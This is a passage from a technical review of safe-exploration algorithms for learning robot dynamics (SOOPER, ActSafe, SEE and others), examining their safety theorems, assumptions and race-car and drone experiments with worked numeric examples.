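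The theorem doesn't cover these runs, because the program checked plans against 15 random samples of the dynamics rather than all plausible dynamics, and left out the extra safety margin that the theory requires for sampling. If the real car were one more random sample, it would have a 1 in 16 chance, at any given step of a fixed plan, of being closer to a barrier than all the others. The models were also weighted sums of 9 basis functions for the car and 21 for the drone, which left much less to learn than a general GP would. The drone also began with data spread over its whole allowed range of states and inputs, which someone would first have to collect safely.

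### SOOPER: a cautious policy as fallback

SageDynX needs a safe set that the system can stay in. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead needs a complete policy that is safe but may perform poorly. This policy can come from a simulator or old data. SOOPER also uses a looser definition of safety, which requires the expected sum of the costs at each step, discounted by a factor γ per step, not to exceed a budget d.

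Before each action, SOOPER estimates what the run would cost if it took that action now and followed the cautious policy from then on. It takes the action only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where t is the current step and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking action a in state s. Otherwise it uses the cautious policy. Suppose that d = 10 and γ = 0.9. At step 5, the run has cost 3 and Q is 8, so the total is 3 + 0.59 × 8 = 7.7 and SOOPER takes the action. At step 8, the run has cost 6 and Q is 12. The total is now 6 + 0.43 × 12 = 11.2, so SOOPER switches to the cautious policy.

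Calculating the worst cost over all plausible models would be intractable, so SOOPER uses its average model and adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty at each step. The proven penalty is

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) β/σ

per unit of standard deviation, where n is the number of state variables, σ the noise level and C the larger of the highest possible cost per step and the kernel's highest variance. With γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and C = 1, λ is 5,940. A standard deviation of only 0.001 at every step then adds 594 to the estimated total, although no run can cost more than 100. With a budget of 10, SOOPER would always fall back on the cautious policy until the uncertainty was below about 0.00002.

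SOOPER trains its main policy inside the learned model. A simulated run ends whenever the fallback policy would take over, and the main policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. The main policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more itself. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages it to gather data, including data that do not immediately raise the reward but allow more policies to be certified as safe.

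The safety theorem states that every episode respects the expected-cost budget with probability at least 1 − δ. A second theorem limits the total shortfall from the best safe policy over N episodes to the order of

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ is the information gain from about N log N measurements. If this grows more slowly than N, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. That requires Γ to grow more slowly than the seventh root of N, apart from logarithms. The squared exponential kernel satisfies this. By the best known rates, a Matérn kernel does so only if ν is more than three times the number of inputs, so a system with four state variables and two controls would need ν above 18.

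Both theorems assume known bounds on the slope and RKHS norm, and normally distributed noise. They also assume that each episode starts from a state drawn from a fixed distribution. A team can arrange this for a small race car by carrying it back to the start after every run, but not for a rover on Mars.

The cautious policy must meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, since otherwise the fallback may be unsafe. From every state, its expected future cost must also be no higher than the best policy's. If it were much higher somewhere on the best policy's route, SOOPER would keep blocking that route even with a perfect model.

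The analysis also requires strict feasibility, meaning that the best policy's expected cost is strictly below d. SOOPER's pessimistic estimates are too high while any uncertainty remains, so a policy that used the entire budget would keep triggering the fallback. Without strict feasibility, exploration is still safe, but the convergence theorem doesn't apply. This can matter in practice because the fastest way around an obstacle often uses all the risk the budget allows.

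### Testing SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The team first trained cautious policies for five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, then let SOOPER continue learning with the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks. Its final reward was about as high as, or higher than, that of any other method that stayed within the budget. The comparison included SAILR, a safe exploration method that also relies on a backup policy, and two standard methods for constrained problems that don't guarantee safety during learning.

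In another test, the cautious policy was learned from two million recorded transitions of a simulated robot navigating to a goal. SOOPER again improved on this policy without exceeding the budget, and earned more reward than the other methods. It also learned to swing up a pole on a cart from small greyscale images, using a model that predicted a neural network's summary of each image instead of the physical state.

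The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. Delays in the steering and the camera system made the car harder to predict than the theory assumes.

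In the simulations, the team judged safety by the average cost over 128 runs. This suits a budget on expected cost, but individual runs could still have gone badly. The team also added up costs without discounting, while the theorem limits the discounted total.

### Exploring first and earning later

ActSafe (As et al., 2024) works in two phases, much like StageOpt. It first learns the dynamics and enlarges the set of policies it can certify as safe, ignoring reward, and then looks for the best policy in that set. Like SOOPER, it limits expected cost and restarts between episodes.

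ActSafe's performance guarantee applies only to the final policy. Suppose that the best policy earns a reward of 10 per episode, and that a learner earns 2 in each of its first 500 episodes and 10 in each of the next 500. The learner has found the best policy but given up 4,000 in reward along the way. SOOPER's theorem includes this loss, but a guarantee for the final policy does not. The loss is unimportant if the first 500 episodes are laboratory tests, but it matters if a machine has to do useful work from its first day.

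The two-phase method in the car and drone experiments was modelled on ActSafe but needed no restarts. The results suggest that exploring without regard to the task is slow, though they don't test ActSafe directly.

### Learning the probability of staying safe

The methods above predict the next state from the current one. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, instead learn where the system is likely to be at each moment. Their systems move in continuous time under random disturbances that can depend on the state, such as a drone flying through a patch of turbulence. A few parameters θ describe each control strategy. In each round the learner runs one strategy many times, estimates the distribution of states at a chosen time t, and calculates the probability that the system is in the safe region. A kernel method then estimates this probability,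 with confidence bounds, for other strategies and times.

The learner tries a strategy only if the lower bounds show that at each moment the system is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, and that with probability at least 1 − ξ it ends where someone can reset it. The first requirement applies to each moment separately, so, like a per-round guarantee, it can allow far more than a fraction ε of trajectories to leave the safe region at some point.

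The method needs at least one strategy known to be safe and one known to allow a reset, though the same strategy can meet both requirements. It also assumes that the distribution of states varies smoothly with the strategy, time and position, and that the user knows upper bounds on the RKHS norms of the safety and reset probabilities.

Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees that exploration is safe and that the estimates are accurate to within a multiple of η, a tolerance the user chooses. For sufficiently smooth systems, the number of strategies, N, grows like 1/η³, and N³ runs of each are enough. At those rates, halving η means eight times as many strategies and 512 times as many runs of each, or 4,096 times as many runs in total.

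The estimates are accurate only for strategies the learner has certified as safe, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave the size of that set to future work. A run that never gets beyond the first safe strategy would still satisfy the theorem, so the method has no completeness guarantee.

In their simulation, a vehicle had to stay within a square and finish near its starting point, with strong disturbances in one part of the square. After 1,000 rounds with ε and ξ both at 10%, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities across all strategies was 0.70. Predicting 50% for every strategy would give an error of at most 0.25. The model's predictions fall towards zero far from its data, so it predicted that most untried strategies were unsafe. Without safety requirements, the learner explored much more widely and the error fell to 0.002.

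### An equilibrium between zone and model

A more accurate model lets the learner explore a larger zone, and data from a larger zone make the model more accurate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* defines the end of exploration as the point where neither can improve the other. Its model assigns to every state and action a set of possible next states. A feasible zone is a collection of state-action pairs in which every state meets the constraint and every possible next state also belongs to some pair in the zone. The algorithm, SEE, alternates between two steps:

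1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It learns the true transitions inside that zone, and uses a limit L on the slope of the dynamics to rule out possible transitions outside it.

Suppose states are whole numbers that must not exceed 5. The learner has seen action 1 lead from state 3 to state 4. If L = 1, the same action in state 4 must lead to 3, 4 or 5. If the learner already has a safe action for each of these states, it can add the pair of state 4 and action 1 to its zone. If it assumes L = 2, the action might also lead to 6, so the learner can't try it.

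The paper proves that the zone never shrinks, that the model never becomes less certain, and that SEE reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states and actions. It also proves that once the learner has found the largest zone its model allows, that zone can grow only if the learner can rule out some transition outside it. Since the learner can collect data only inside the zone, it must assume some link between transitions inside and outside, such as a slope limit.

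The dynamics must be deterministic, L must not be too low, and the first model must include the true transitions. The learner can start a run from any state it chooses, but nobody can interrupt a run to prevent a violation. Ruling out every impossible transition is NP-hard, so the practical version uses a simpler test. This test never removes a true transition, so it doesn't endanger safety, but it may leave the zone smaller than necessary.

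The experiments show how little an equilibrium may amount to. In the first task, the learner pushed an object along a line and had to keep its position and speed within limits. The correct L was 1.73. The table shows how much of the largest zone possible under the true dynamics SEE found with different values:

| Assumed L | Rounds | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
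| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of about 16% stopped exploration almost at once. All four runs ended because the algorithm could not expand any further, so reaching that point does not show how much the learner explored. For a pendulum, SEE found 52% of the largest possible zone with the standard settings, but only 10% when the initial model allowed larger errors, with a radius of 4 instead of 3. None of the reported experiments had a constraint violation.

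### Replacing Gaussian processes with neural networks

GPs become slow with large data sets, and their usual kernels aren't suited to images. SOOPER's experiments therefore use an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same prediction task, and measure the model's uncertainty by the spread of their predictions. The program also learns the reward and cost functions, which the theory treats as known.

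SOOPER's theorems require the model to be calibrated, which here means that in every episode, the true dynamics lie within β standard deviations of the prediction for every state and action. With a GP, this follows with high probability from the kernel, the norm bound and the noise assumption. These assumptions may be wrong, but the user can state them exactly. With the ensemble, calibration has to be assumed directly because it isn't derived from other assumptions.

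The members of an ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong where they have no data. Suppose five networks have learned how a car brakes on dry roads, and on ice they predict 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 metres per second squared. The standard deviation is 0.06, so with β = 2 the band runs from about 4.9 to 5.1, but the true value may be 1. The learner would then wrongly predict that the car can stop in time. Because the error bars are narrow, nothing would lead it to explore braking on ice more carefully, so both safety and convergence could fail.

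*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* notes that users can recalibrate such a model by comparing its error bars with its actual errors. But recalibration works only for situations like those in the data, and exploration takes the system into new ones. It also corrects the error bars only on average, while the theorems need them to hold everywhere.

The theory in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* would also apply to other models that had a proven error band and a similar limit on how much there is to learn. SOOPER's ensembles have neither. Its results on the race car and in simulation show that the ensembles' uncertainty estimates were good enough for those tasks, starting from those cautious policies.
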